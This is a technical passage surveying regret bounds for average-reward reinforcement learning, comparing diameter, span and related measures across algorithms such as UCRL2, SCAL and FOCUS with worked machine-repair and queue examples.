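Outside help creates the same difficulty. Dai studies learners with a reset action that returns them to a starting state in one step and gives a reward of 0, as when an operator replaces a worn part of a robot. If this action is added to the repair machine with r = 0, the best policy is to play "fast" and reset after every breakdown. This policy averages 0.999 per step, and the span drops from 900,000 to about 1. Measured by the span, recovery loses almost no reward, although a technician is needed about ten times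 in every 10,000 steps.

Dai therefore gives each reset a separate reward of −1, and focuses on problems where the best policy gains nothing from resetting. The repair machine is not one of these problems, because resets raise its optimal average from 0.9 to 0.999 per step. Its owner has to decide how much output one visit from the technician is worth. If the owner counts a visit as a loss of 200 points, "fast" with resets averages about 0.8 per step, and "careful" is again the better policy.

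## Measures that leave out remote or irrelevant states

Queues have many states that a good policy almost never reaches but that can dominate the diameter and the bias span. A normally short queue could fill up, and the time this takes counts towards the diameter even though a full queue is undesirable.

### A queue that almost never fills

*Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (Anselmi, Gaujal and Rebuffi, 2023) studies a processor that serves jobs from a queue. The state is the number of jobs present, which changes by at most one per step. A job leaves when the processor finishes it or when its deadline passes, and each missed deadline costs C. The learner chooses the processor's speed, weighing energy use against missed deadlines. It learns from a single run without resets.

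The diameter D of this MDP grows roughly like S^S, where S is the number of states. As the queue fills, more jobs leave because of their deadlines and fewer new ones arrive, so filling the last places takes extremely long. The bias span grows only in proportion to S, because one more job in the queue lowers future reward by at most C.

As a small example, suppose the queue holds at most ten jobs, so S = 11. With s jobs present and the processor at speed a (0 or 1), each step adds a job with probability (1 − s/10)/12 and removes one with probability (s + a)/12. If the processor always idles (a = 0), the long-run shares of time spent with each number of jobs are as follows.

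| Jobs present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps | 38.6% | 38.6% | 17.3% | 4.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 4×10⁻⁹% |

Idling is also the fastest way to fill the queue, and filling it from empty takes about 31 billion steps on average, which is the diameter. At one step a second, that would take about a thousand years.

The proof by Anselmi and colleagues uses these shares in place of the number of states. In UCRL2's analysis, the estimation errors in a state add up to something proportional to the square root of the number of visits. If the learner visits all S states equally often, the total over T steps is proportional to

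S·√(T/S) = √(S·T)

With uneven visits, the total is smaller. If m(s) is the share of steps spent in state s, it is proportional to

√T · Σ √m(s)

The square roots of the shares in the table sum to about 2.0, the same as for four states visited equally often. A larger queue hardly changes this sum, as the next table shows for the same arrival and deadline rates (with a step lasting 1/(S+1) time units).

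| Jobs that fit | Diameter | Upper limit on the span | Equivalent number of evenly visited states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11,500 | 5·C | 3.7 |
| 10 | 3.1×10¹⁰ | 10·C | 4.0 |
| 20 | 3.1×10²⁶ | 20·C | 4.2 |

As the queue grows, the last column approaches 4.4.

A coupling argument shows that whatever speeds the learner chooses, and however its policy changes, it is never more likely to have s or more jobs present than a processor that always idles. The idle policy therefore limits how much time any learner, including one that is still exploring, spends in the longer queues.

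The proof also uses the fact that one step cannot change the value of the state by much. UCRL2's analysis multiplies each estimation error by D, because the error might move probability between any two states. Here the learner knows which transitions are possible, so an error only moves probability between neighbouring queue lengths. In the small instance, the biases of neighbouring queue lengths differ under any policy by at most about 18 times r_max, the largest reward per step.

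### Why the diameter returns in the second term

The resulting theorem bounds the expected regret of a slightly modified UCRL2 by

19·√( E₂·A·T·ln(2AT) ) + 97·r_max·D²·S·A·max(Q, T^(1/4))·ln²(2AT)

E₂ combines the visit shares of the idle policy with the differences in bias between neighbouring states, and it stays below a limit that does not depend on S. The first term is therefore free of both S and D, and it dominates once T is large enough. The second term contains D², and Q is worse still:

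Q = (10·D/m)²·ln( (10·D/m)⁴ )

Here m is the share of steps with a full queue when the processor always runs at top speed.

In the small instance, the first term alone falls below r_max·T after about 11 million steps, or 130 days at one step a second. But m is about 5×10⁻¹², and the second term stays above r_max·T for about 5×10⁷⁶ steps. The ordinary UCRL2 bound, with the full diameter and δ at 0.05, falls below r_max·T after about 2×10²⁸ steps. The theorem with the S-free leading term is therefore less informative than the UCRL2 bound at any horizon that might matter, although it is better asymptotically.

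The second term comes from the difference between the values in the learner's optimistic model and the true values. The proof controls this term once the learner has enough data on even the least-tried action in its rarest state. Anselmi and colleagues acknowledge that the term is very large and consider it interesting for the method of proof.

A related result removes D altogether. Weber, Bušić and Zhu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Regret Bounds for Admission Control*, consider an operator who accepts or rejects arriving jobs of m classes. The operator knows the rewards, the waiting costs and the speed of the servers, and has to learn only how often each class arrives. Every arrival is informative about these rates, however long the queue is at the time, so the learner can predict what happens in a nearly full queue without ever having seen one. Its expected regret is at most of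 order

S·log T + √( m·T·log T )

although the diameter is exponential in the number of waiting places.

With its constants included, this bound becomes informative within a time that a real system could run. In one setting that Weber and colleagues simulate, with five servers, two job classes and room for 20 jobs, this takes about 66 million time units, in which about 130 million jobs arrive. They also find that the regret of every algorithm they test is far below its theoretical limit. The guarantee requires an exact planning method, policy iteration. With value iteration, which stops at an approximate solution, the bound may grow exponentially with the size of the queue.

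### Travel between neighbouring states

Bourel, Maillard and Talebi (2020), in *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, also use the fact that an estimation error only matters for the possible next states. For each state s, let N(s) be the set of states to which some action can lead from s in one step. The local diameter is

D_s = max over x, y in N(s) of [ min over policies π of E(steps from x to y under π) ]

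Their algorithm, UCRL3, learns without resets in any communicating MDP, and its regret is asymptotically at most of order

[ D + √( Σ max(1, D_s²·L(s,a)) ) ]·√( T·ln(T/δ) )

The sum runs over all state-action pairs, and L(s,a) measures how random the next state is. It is zero when the next state is certain, and it is at most the number of possible next states minus one.

The local diameter is much smaller than D when the learner can travel far only in small steps and can undo each step quickly. In RiverSwim, a benchmark in which the learner swims along a chain of states against a current, D is 328 with 100 states, but no local diameter exceeds 6.67. Without constants and the factor that depends on T, UCRL2's bound is about 46,400 and UCRL3's is about 408. Most of the 408 comes from D, which is still a separate term in UCRL3's bound. A lower-order term in that bound also contains D, and that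 term alone exceeds T for the first 2.9 billion steps. UCRL2's bound exceeds T for about the first 9×10¹³ steps.

Gradual wear is a similar case. Suppose a machine has 100 stages of wear, and mending one stage takes 100 steps on average. No action changes the wear by more than one stage, so a single mistake can set the learner back by only one stage. Full recovery from the worst stage takes 10,000 steps, but no local diameter exceeds 200 if wearing down a stage is no slower than mending it.

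In the repair example, one use of "fast" can take the machine from Working to Broken. Both are possible next states of Working, so the local diameter of Working includes the whole repair. If repairs take a million steps, the local diameter is a million, the same as D. The bound's square-root term is only about 63,000, because L is small when breaks are rare, but the bound also includes D in full.

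The local diameter also fails in the queue example. It is 39 steps with one job present but again about 31 billion with nine, because the next states then include a full queue. UCRL3's bound does not weight the local diameters by how often the learner visits each state, so the nearly full queue dominates the sum. Bourel and colleagues note that the local and global diameters coincide in the MDP that Jaksch and colleagues used to prove their lower bound, so UCRL3's bound does not contradict it.

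### Independent parts that never line up

A large diameter can also come from treating several separate systems as one. *Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Xu and Tewari, 2020) describes two rings of four positions each, numbered 0 to 3. At every step, the learner moves one place forward or back on each ring. Both positions switch between odd and even, so their sum stays even if it starts even. The learner can therefore never get from (0,0) to (0,1), so the joint diameter is infinite.

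This does no harm, because the learner can do equally well on each ring wherever it starts. The joint bias span is at most the sum of the two separate diameters, which is 4 if there is one action for each direction. (The communicating diameter is only 2, as the learner can reach any position with the same parity in two steps.)

Even when every combination of the parts' states is reachable, some combinations may occur very rarely. For example, two copies of the machine with two-step repairs each have a diameter of 1,000. But to get from both working to both broken, the learner has to wait until one machine breaks while the other is under repair, or until both break at once. This takes about 335,000 steps on average, even if the learner plays "fast" on both. The span for the pair is only about 4 if their rewards are added together.

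For learning without resets, Xu and Tewari prove that any algorithm has regret of at least order √(span·L·T) in some factored MDP, where L limits how many combinations of states and actions affect any one part. The bounds for two of their algorithms use the joint diameter, so they guarantee nothing on the rings. The bound for a third uses a version of the span that accounts for the separate parts.

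These results require the learner to know how the system divides into parts. The division doesn't shorten recovery within a part, and it fails if the parts interact, as when both machines wait for the same technician.

### Measures for states that the learner leaves for good

Several recent measures count the time needed to leave states such as Crated instead of the time needed for a return, which is impossible. They come from settings where the learner can sample any state without travelling there, or is given a fixed dataset, so it loses no reward while learning.

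Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, allow any finite MDP, including those with traps. A state is transient under a policy if the policy eventually leaves it for good, and recurrent if the policy keeps returning to it. Their transient-time parameter is

B = max over policies π and states s of E(steps from s to a state that is recurrent under π)

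They show that the bias span is not enough when there are traps, with an example much like the irreparable machine (ε = 0). On that machine, "careful" stays where it is and earns a constant reward in each state. In such MDPs the span compares each state with its own long-run average, so here it is zero. But a learner needs about 1,000 samples of "fast" to see a single break, and B is 1,000 because "fast" takes that long to end up in Broken.

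With free sampling, a number of samples of order

S·A·(B + H)/c²

is enough to find a policy whose long-run average is within c of the best from every state, where H is the span. No algorithm can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors. For the irreparable machine and c = 0.1, this is about 400,000 samples without constants and logarithms. Breaking a simulated machine loses nothing, so a trap does not prevent this guarantee as it prevents low regret.

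For weakly communicating MDPs, the sample bound depends on H instead of B + H. On the machine with million-step repairs, H is 900,000, so the bound is about 900 times as large as for the machine that cannot be repaired. The difference is this large because the goal is a good long-run average reward, not a high reward over a fixed horizon.

Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning*, analyse an algorithm that estimates the value of each action directly, without building a model. In every round it draws one sample for each state-action pair. They consider weakly communicating MDPs and replace the diameter with the larger of two times:

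- the diameter of the closed set of states in which the process eventually stays
- the longest expected time that any policy takes to reach this set from outside

For the crated machine with million-step repairs, the first is a million and the second is 1. The analysis also uses a hitting time, which is the longest expected time that any policy optimal from every state takes to reach a set of states it is certain to reach. The hitting time for this machine is also a million, because "careful" must wait that long in Broken.

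These finite measures make a guarantee possible, but a weak one. When the first measure is the largest quantity involved, the number of rounds grows with its eighth power. For the crated machine and a shortfall of 0.1, the formula gives about 2×10⁵⁴ rounds even without its constant factor, whereas Zurek and Chen's formula gives about 5×10⁸ samples. Kar and colleagues say their result does not improve on that earlier one in the worst case. It shows how fast this particular algorithm converges on a fixed MDP.

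### When visit frequencies help with recovery

Three of these measures give very different results for the repair example. The sturdy machine is the one that breaks only once in a million uses.

| Machine | Largest local diameter | Share of steps in Broken under "fast" | Transient time B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sturdy | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |
| Two-step repairs | 1,000 | 0.2% | 2 |
| Million-step repairs | 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1,000,000 |
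| Irreparable | infinite | 100% | 1,000 |

Unlike the local diameter, the visit shares distinguish the sturdy machine from the one with million-step repairs. The relevant shares are those under "fast", the policy that spends the most time in Broken. Like the idle policy in the queue, it limits how often any learner can be in the bad state.

Under "careful", the long-run share of time spent in Broken is zero on all four machines. Weighting states by how often the best policy visits them would therefore remove Broken from the measure, even when repairs take a million steps. That would be a mistake for a learner that doesn't yet know the best policy, because UCRL2's exploration keeps the machine broken for nearly 7,000 years by the earlier estimate.

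Even a learner that doesn't collect its own data may need data from outside the states a good policy usually visits. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) studies a learner that receives a fixed set of data and cannot act. It defines a policy's hitting radius as the longest expected time to reach a central state from any starting state, with the central state chosen to minimize this time. Its guarantee requires data from each state in proportion to how often the good policy visits it, plus a fixed amount of order (hitting radius)² from every state.

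The second part applies even to states whose long-run frequency under the policy is zero. Zurek and colleagues prove that without data from these states, no amount of data from the policy's long-run states is enough in general. For "careful" on the machine with million-step repairs, the radius is a million, so the guarantee requires on the order of 10¹² samples from Broken. The guarantee covers every starting state, and a learner that starts in a bad state needs to know the way back, however rarely a good policy would go there.

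A low visit frequency also doesn't justify leaving out a state that is a single step away from a common one. Under "fast", the earlier machine with a one-in-a-billion chance of lasting damage is damaged for only about 0.1 percent of its steps. But one unlucky step from Working lowers expected future reward by about 997,000, so an error in estimating that transition can matter a great deal in the state where the learner spends most of its time. In the queue, by contrast, a disaster would require many unlikely arrivals in a row, and the learner could respond after each one.

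The queue result therefore depends on every policy, including those the learner tries out, mostly avoiding the bad states, and on no single step losing much. The machine with million-step repairs has neither property. On that machine, the learner cannot explore "fast" without risking Broken.

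## Choosing an algorithm whose guarantee uses a sharper measure

UCRL2's regret bound holds with the hitting cost in place of the diameter, without any change to the algorithm. The bias span can be much smaller than either, but UCRL2's regret does not shrink with it. A learner needs a different algorithm to benefit from a small span, and which algorithm to use depends mainly on whether the learner has an upper bound on the span beforehand.

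### With a known limit on the span

An upper limit on the span is sometimes easy to find. If a machine's owner knows that repairs take at most 3,600 steps on average, and that each step loses at most one point, then the span is at most 3,600, however rarely the machine breaks.

REGAL.C, an algorithm by Bartlett and Tewari, works like UCRL2 but ignores every plausible MDP whose span exceeds a limit c, which it takes as input. Its regret is at most of order c·S·√(A·T), up to logarithmic factors. Bartlett and Tewari gave no efficient way to find the best MDP among those that remain. Fruit and colleagues suspect that a best MDP may not exist, because some of the candidates may have different optimal average rewards in different states.

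Their own algorithm, SCAL, limits the optimistic values instead of the models. In each round of planning, it computes a value u(s) for every state as UCRL2 does, and then replaces it with

min( u(s), c + min over x of u(x) )

SCAL caps each state's estimated value at c above the lowest state's. If a capped value lies between the values of two actions, SCAL chooses between those actions at random.

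The ceiling matters most for states the learner has never reached. In the settle-or-try example, suppose Goal is unreachable (ε = 0) and the learner has tried to reach it n times by step one million. With δ = 0.05, SCAL's confidence intervals still allow a success probability of up to about 310/n for the next try. SCAL can value Goal at most c above Start, so the estimated gain from another try is at most about 310·c/n, against a loss of 1/2. SCAL therefore stops after about 620·c tries, which is 620 for c = 1 and 620,000 for c = 1,000. This number grows only with the logarithm of the step count.

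If the true span is at most c, SCAL's regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

max(1, c)·√( Γ·S·A·T·ln(T/δ) )

where Γ is again the largest number of next states for any action. A cautious user might choose a c larger than the diameter, which would make this worse than UCRL's bound. Fruit and colleagues suggest running both planning methods at each revision and following the policy whose values have the smaller span. The regret then scales with the smaller of c and D.

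One experiment compared SCAL with UCRL on a small MDP in which the learner has a choice in only one of three states. One action has a small chance q of leading to the worst state. The diameter is about 1/q, but the span stays close to 1. Over 20 runs of 25 million steps, UCRL's average regret grew in proportion to 1/q, because it kept trying to reach the worst state in case that state was a good one. With q at 0.005, SCAL had lower regret than UCRL for every limit on the span that was tested, and its regret was lowest with the smallest limits. With q at 0, the diameter is infinite, and UCRL's regret was linear, while SCAL soon found the best policy.

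As on the sturdy machine, the diameter is large here because a state is hard to reach, and recovery from the worst state loses only about one point. The experiment therefore does not test SCAL on slow recovery.

### When the limit is too low

SCAL has no regret guarantee if c is below the true span. Fruit and colleagues explain that it then converges to the best policy whose span is at most c, which can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy overall.

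Their two-state example shows how this happens. Staying put gives a reward of 1/2 in one state and 1 in the other, and switching gives 0. The best policy moves to the better state and stays there, which earns 1 per step and has a span of 1. If c is 0.6, the best permitted policy leaves the better state with probability 1/4 at every step. Leaving narrows the difference between the two states to 0.6, but it also permanently lowers the average reward to 0.6.

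A limit that is too high only increases the bound in proportion, so someone who is unsure should choose a generous one.

### Algorithms that do not need the limit

Bartlett and Tewari also proposed REGAL.D, which needs no limit on the span as input. It subtracts a penalty proportional to the span from each plausible MDP's average reward. The right penalty depends on how long the learner will follow the resulting policy, which the learner does not know in advance. REGAL.D therefore sets ℓ, its estimate of this length, to 2 steps, then 4, then 8 and so on, and uses a penalty of k/√ℓ times the span, where k is proportional to S up to logarithms. The theorem gives a regret bound of order H·√(S³·A·T), up to logarithmic factors, where H is the true span.

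The published proof has a gap. Over a stretch of n steps, estimation errors add up to H̃·k·√n to the regret, where H̃ is the span of the MDP that the algorithm chose, and the penalty offsets H̃·k·n/√ℓ of this. The two amounts cancel if n equals ℓ, as the proof assumes. But a stretch also ends when the number of uses of some action doubles, and n can then be smaller than ℓ. The remainder is

H̃·k·( √n − n/√ℓ )

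and the only limit on H̃ is H + √ℓ/k. If the stretch ends after a quarter of its guessed length, the √ℓ/k part alone contributes ℓ/4, which is as much as the learner could possibly lose in that stretch. The stretch makes up about a fifth of the steps since the algorithm last started again from ℓ = 2. The proof therefore does not rule out losing a fixed share of all steps. This does not show that REGAL.D performs badly, only that its guarantee lacks a valid proof.

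*Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (Zhang and Ji, 2019) improved the rate to √(H·S·A·T), up to logarithmic factors. Its algorithm, EBF, learns about the bias from whole journeys between states. If a learner travels from state s to state s′ using only optimal actions, its total reward minus ρ* for each step is on average h(s) − h(s′). On the repair machine with r = 0 and ρ* = 0.9, a repair that takes 1.2 million steps suggests that Broken is worth 1.08 million points less than Working. UCRL2 does not use this information because it only counts transitions and ignores their order.

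EBF still needs an upper bound on the span as input. If the diameter is finite, Zhang and Ji obtain regret of order √(D·S·A·T) without that input. They describe EBF as hard to implement efficiently, and their theorems cover only MDPs with at least 20 states and 20 actions.

An efficient algorithm that reaches the span-based rate without prior knowledge came from Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*. Their algorithm, PMEVI-DT, also estimates bias differences from journeys, and it restricts optimistic planning to values that agree with the estimates. In place of a known limit, it assumes that the span is at most T^(1/5). If that is true, its regret is at most of order

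√( H·S·A·T ) + H·S^(5/2)·A^(3/2)·T^(9/20)

up to logarithms.

Slow recovery makes the journey estimates much less useful, because their margin of error includes twice the regret so far divided by the number of journeys. On the machine with million-step repairs and r = 0, each breakdown and its repair count as two journeys and add about 900,000 points to the regret. The margin therefore stays at about 900,000 points or more, however many breakdowns the learner has seen, and the difference the learner is trying to estimate is also about 900,000 points.

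Boone and Zhang's own experiments show a related weakness. On a five-state version of RiverSwim, algorithms with the new planning method behaved almost identically to the originals. They explain that most of the regret comes from the early phase, when the learner has no usable information about the bias. On a three-state version, regret fell sharply when they gave the algorithm prior knowledge that each state was better than the one before it by at least a certain amount. An owner could similarly specify that Working is worth at least some number of points more than Broken.

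### Burn-in and lower-order terms

The leading term of a regret bound is the one that dominates as T goes to infinity, and the others are lower-order terms. Zamir and colleagues define the burn-in as the number of steps after which an algorithm's regret is of order √(H·S·A·T), the best possible rate, up to logarithms. For example, suppose that a bound is

√(H·S·A·T) + H·S²·A

The second term is the smaller one once T exceeds H·S³·A, which is the burn-in.

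PMEVI-DT, mentioned earlier, has a burn-in of H¹⁰·S⁴⁰·A²⁰, which is about 4×10⁷⁷ steps with million-step repairs and r = 0. The burn-in can overstate the problem, because a bound may be well below T long before it reaches the best rate. But this theorem applies only if the span is at most T^(1/5), so it gives no guarantee for the first 6×10²⁹ steps.

Zamir and colleagues reduce these numbers greatly with an algorithm called FOCUS. It discounts future rewards very slightly, with γ = 1 − 1/T, and plans with optimistic values under a ceiling like SCAL's. If the ceiling is at least twice the true span, its regret is at most of order

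√( V·S·A ) + Γ·(ceiling)·S·A

up to logarithms. V is the variance of the next state's value, added up over the steps that the learner actually takes. Playing "careful" adds nothing to V because its outcome is certain. With million-step repairs, a breakdown and its repair add about 1.6×10¹² on average, and V stops growing once the learner plays only "careful". In the worst case V is of order H·T, which gives the rate √(H·S·A·T).

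The burn-in of FOCUS is H·S³·A when the span is known. When it is unknown, Zamir and colleagues set the ceiling to √(T/(S³·A)), and the burn-in rises to H²·S³·A. Their lower bound shows that for learners that do not know the span, the lower-order term must grow at least as fast as H².

The next table shows when each complete bound falls below T on the repair machine, ignoring constants and logarithms. UCRL2's bound uses the hitting cost, and SCAL's limit equals the span.

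| Average repair time | Reward in Broken | UCRL2 | SCAL | FOCUS, span known | FOCUS, span unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 steps | 0.89 | 9.7×10¹⁰ | 8×10⁸ | 1.6×10⁵ | 1.6×10⁹ |
| 1,000,000 steps | 0 | 8×10¹² | 6.5×10¹² | 1.4×10⁷ | 1.3×10¹³ |

When repairs are quick, UCRL2 does as well as the newer algorithms. When they are slow and the broken machine earns nothing, knowing the span shortens the time until the bound becomes informative by a factor of about 900,000. Without that knowledge, FOCUS's bound becomes informative later than UCRL2's, although its leading term is far smaller. At T = 10¹², FOCUS's leading term is about 1.9×10⁹, or 0.2 percent of T, but its lower-order term is about 1.3×10¹³, or thirteen times T, so the bound is vacuous.

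The constants would increase all these figures. For UCRL2, they multiply the threshold by between 19,000 and 50,000. Zamir and colleagues do not state the constants in their bound, but the algorithm itself gives an idea of their size. After N uses of an action, FOCUS adds a bonus of at least

32·(ceiling)·ln( 9·S²·A·T/δ ) / N

to its value. With the ceiling at 1.8 million, T at 10¹⁰ and δ at 0.05, this bonus exceeds the largest possible reward until the learner has used the action 1.7 billion times. At one step a second, that takes 55 years, whereas the table's 14 million steps would take less than six months.

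### The ceiling at short horizons

Algorithms that don't need to be given a limit still set one internally, and at short horizons it can be far too low. At T = 10,000 with two states and two actions, FOCUS sets its limit to 25 points, and PMEVI-DT's limit is about 6. On the machine with million-step repairs and r = 0, a breakdown at the start of that period loses 8,955 points.

This changes the learner's choice. Using "fast" gains 0.1 points and breaks the machine with probability 0.001. If a breakdown seems to lose at most 25 points, the expected loss per use seems to be at most 0.025 points, so "fast" looks better than "careful". FOCUS would therefore choose "fast" even if it had estimated every transition probability perfectly. The ceiling must exceed 100 points before "careful" can look better, which requires about 160,000 steps for FOCUS and 10¹⁰ for PMEVI-DT.

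This is consistent with the theorems, which guarantee nothing at such horizons. But someone who picks an algorithm because it needs no prior knowledge may not realise that, over a short run, it acts as if no mistake could lose much reward.

Zamir and colleagues also suggest estimating the diameter first and replacing the ceiling with the estimate if the estimate is lower. They allow √(T/(S³·A)) steps for the estimation. Even at T = 10¹², that is only 250,000 steps, a quarter of the average repair time.

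### Losses that the reward leaves out

A constrained MDP handles damage that the reward function leaves out, such as the oil leak from the broken machine. The learner maximises its average reward while keeping the long-run average of a second quantity above a threshold. For example, the owner could require the machine to be in the Working state at least 99 percent of the time.

Yu, Baek and Lee study this problem for weakly communicating MDPs in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026). They prove that the constraint can be replaced by a suitably weighted term in the reward without changing the optimal value. A learner can therefore optimize this combined reward and adjust the weight as it goes. When rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, their algorithm has regret and total constraint violation of order T^(2/3), compared with T^(3/4) for the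 best earlier result. It assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin and that the learner knows this margin.

Making the reward account for the damage increases the reward lost during recovery. If repairs take a million steps and r = 0.89, adding one point of reward for each step in Working raises the span from 10,000 to about 1,010,000.

The violation is also a running total in which good periods offset bad ones, so the constraint limits average damage but does not prevent a long breakdown. After 100 million steps in Working, a machine with a 99 percent requirement has a surplus of a million and could spend the next million steps in Broken without any total violation.

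### Whether lower bounds depend on the diameter or the span

The lower bound by Jaksch and colleagues does not show whether regret must grow with the diameter or the span, because the two grow together in their hard MDP. They also grow together in the MDP that Zamir and colleagues use to show that a learner can lose a quarter of T at short horizons.

When the span is known, the guarantee for FOCUS holds even if the diameter is infinite, so a large diameter does not make an MDP hard if the span is small. The rate √(D·S·A·T) is still correct as a worst case over all MDPs with diameter at most D, because the hardest of them have a span of order D.

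Bartlett and Tewari's lower bound of order D_ow·√(S·A·T), which conflicts with these results, had already come under criticism. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to complete the proof with standard methods. They obtained a bound proportional to

D_ow·√( f·S·A·T )

where f is the frequency with which the learner falls out of the rewarding state. Each return takes D_ow steps on average, so f is at most about 1/D_ow, and the bound is at most of order √(D_ow·S·A·T). In Bartlett and Tewari's example, f is about 1/D_ow², and the one-way diameter cancels out completely.

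Osband and Van Roy suggest that the original argument counts some losses twice. A bad decision in the rewarding state can lose up to D_ow points of future reward. That loss already includes the unrewarded steps that follow, so an analysis that counts it at the time of the decision cannot also count those steps. They recommend treating the lower bound as a conjecture, and conjecture instead that some algorithm achieves √(D·S·A·T) regret, up to logarithmic factors. Zhang and Ji later proved this for large T in the MDPs that their theorem covers.

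These are all worst-case results over a class of MDPs. By contrast, the asymptotic limit K(M)·ln(T) from *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* applies to each individual MDP M. To find K(M), one looks for the cheapest way to explore that satisfies two conditions:

- It must collect enough evidence to reject every model that agrees with M wherever the best policies of M keep going, but has different best policies.
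- It must respect the transitions, so that the learner enters each state as often as it leaves it.

The total loss from exploring is the sum of each action's expected loss, which depends on the bias. The formula doesn't include the diameter or the span.

In the repair example, suppose that the learner knows everything except the probabilities of a break and a repair. With million-step repairs and r = 0, it must rule out that "fast" breaks the machine so rarely, or that repairs are so quick, that "fast" is better than "careful". Solving the problem gives about 130 uses of "fast" for each unit of ln(T). Each use has an expected loss of 899.9, so K(M) is about 117,000. This amounts to about 0.3 breakdowns for every tenfold increase in T. By the earlier estimate, UCRL2 needs about 210,000 breakdowns before it stops using "fast".

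On the sturdy machine, K(M) is zero because the best policy, playing "fast", already reveals both unknown probabilities. The two machines have the same diameter, but the learner has to give up reward to get information only on the one with slow repairs.

### Comparing the algorithms

In the table, H is the span, and the last column covers weakly communicating MDPs with an infinite diameter. UCRL2, REGAL.C and SCAL have no burn-in because their bounds never reach the rate √(H·S·A·T).

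| Algorithm | Measure in the bound | Knowledge needed | Burn-in | If the diameter is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | Diameter or hitting cost | None | None | No guarantee unless the hitting cost is finite |
| REGAL.C | Limit on the span | Limit on the span | None | Guarantee holds, but no efficient method |
| SCAL | Limit on the span | Limit on the span | None | Guarantee holds |
| EBF | Limit on the span | Limit on the span | H⁶·S⁴·A⁴ + H⁶·S⁶·A² + H³·S¹²·A³ | Guarantee holds, but hard to implement |
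| PMEVI-DT | Span | None | H¹⁰·S⁴⁰·A²⁰ | Guarantee holds, but the limit on computing time grows with D |
| FOCUS, span known | Span | Span, up to a constant factor | H·S³·A | Guarantee holds |
| FOCUS, span unknown | Span | None | H²·S³·A | Guarantee holds |

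## Acting when no bound is informative

Suppose repairs take a million steps, the Broken state gives no reward, and 10,000 steps are left. Every measure of recovery is then large and every regret bound discussed so far is vacuous, but the owner still has to decide whether the learner may try something new. A breakdown would lose almost as much reward as a trap, so the owner should start by treating Broken as a state to avoid, and then work out what the learner loses by avoiding it.

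### One trial of an unknown action

Suppose the machine has a third action that nobody has tried. The owner believes that one trial has a 5 percent chance of revealing a way to earn 0.1 more per step than "careful", and a 1 percent chance of breaking the machine. Otherwise nothing changes. With T steps left, the trial is worthwhile if

0.05 × 0.1·T > 0.01 × 0.9·(1 − (1−ε)^T)/ε

The left side is the expected gain, which is 50 points for T = 10,000. The right side is the chance of a breakdown times the loss it would cause.

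| Average repair time | Expected loss | Net value of the trial | Highest acceptable chance of a breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 9 | +41 | 5.6% |
| 7,600 steps | 50 | 0 | 1% |
| 100,000 steps | 86 | −36 | 0.58% |
| 1,000,000 steps | 90 | −40 | 0.56% |
| Never repaired | 90 | −40 | 0.56% |

The owner should allow the trial if repairs take 1,000 steps and refuse it if they take a million. When T is far below the repair time, both sides of the inequality grow in proportion to T, so the decision is the same with 1,000 steps left as with 100,000. With million-step repairs, the trial becomes worthwhile once more than about 1.3 million steps remain.

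The mean repair time can mislead here too, so an owner who is unsure how long repairs take should average the losses over the possible repair times. If repairs are equally likely to take 1,000 or a million steps, the expected loss is about 49 and the trial is barely worthwhile. Calculating the loss from the mean of about 500,000 steps would give 89.

It also matters whether the 1 percent applies once or to every use. Suppose the learner needs ten uses to recognise the gain. If there is a 1 percent chance that the action always breaks the machine, the first use reveals whether it does, and the other nine add no risk. If instead every use has a 1 percent chance of breaking it, ten uses lose about 90 points on average, even with 1,000-step repairs, and the owner should refuse.

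The calculation requires probabilities that the learner cannot get from its own experience without taking the risk. An owner who has no basis for estimating them needs another source of information, or a way to make mistakes less damaging.

### Asking a mentor

A mentor who knows the machine can show the learner what to do, so the learner doesn't have to break the machine to find out. Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner with a mentor can have sublinear regret even in MDPs with traps, while asking a sublinear number of questions. They define regret as the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's when both start from the same state. A learner that breaks the machine therefore incurs regret for the whole wait.

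States in this model are points in n-dimensional space, and the learner transfers advice between nearby points. The assumption that makes this safe is called local generalization:

‖P(s, m(s)) − P(s, m(s′))‖ ≤ L·‖s − s′‖

Here m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, and P(s,a) is the distribution of the next state after taking action a in s. The left side is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of next states. If s and s′ are close, taking m(s′) instead of m(s) in state s hardly changes what happens next.

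At each step the learner does the following:

1. It predicts what the mentor would do in the current state.
2. It searches its stored advice for the nearest state in which the mentor recommended that same action.
3. If there is none within a distance of T^(−1/(n+1)), it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
4. Otherwise it follows its prediction.

It also asks about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions at random times over T steps in n dimensions to improve its predictions. With one dimension and 10,000 steps, the distance is 0.01 and it asks about 1,000 of these questions.

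The theorem bounds the regret by a quantity of order

L·T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))·(d·ln T + 1/σ)

and the expected number of questions by one of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))·(d + 1/σ + E[diamⁿ])

where diam is the largest distance between any two states the learner visits. The learner must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and d is the VC dimension of this class, a standard measure of its complexity. The number σ describes how spread out the next states are: no set of states may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed baseline distribution. Plaut and colleagues can drop this condition, and the 1/σ terms with it, if the class also has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement.

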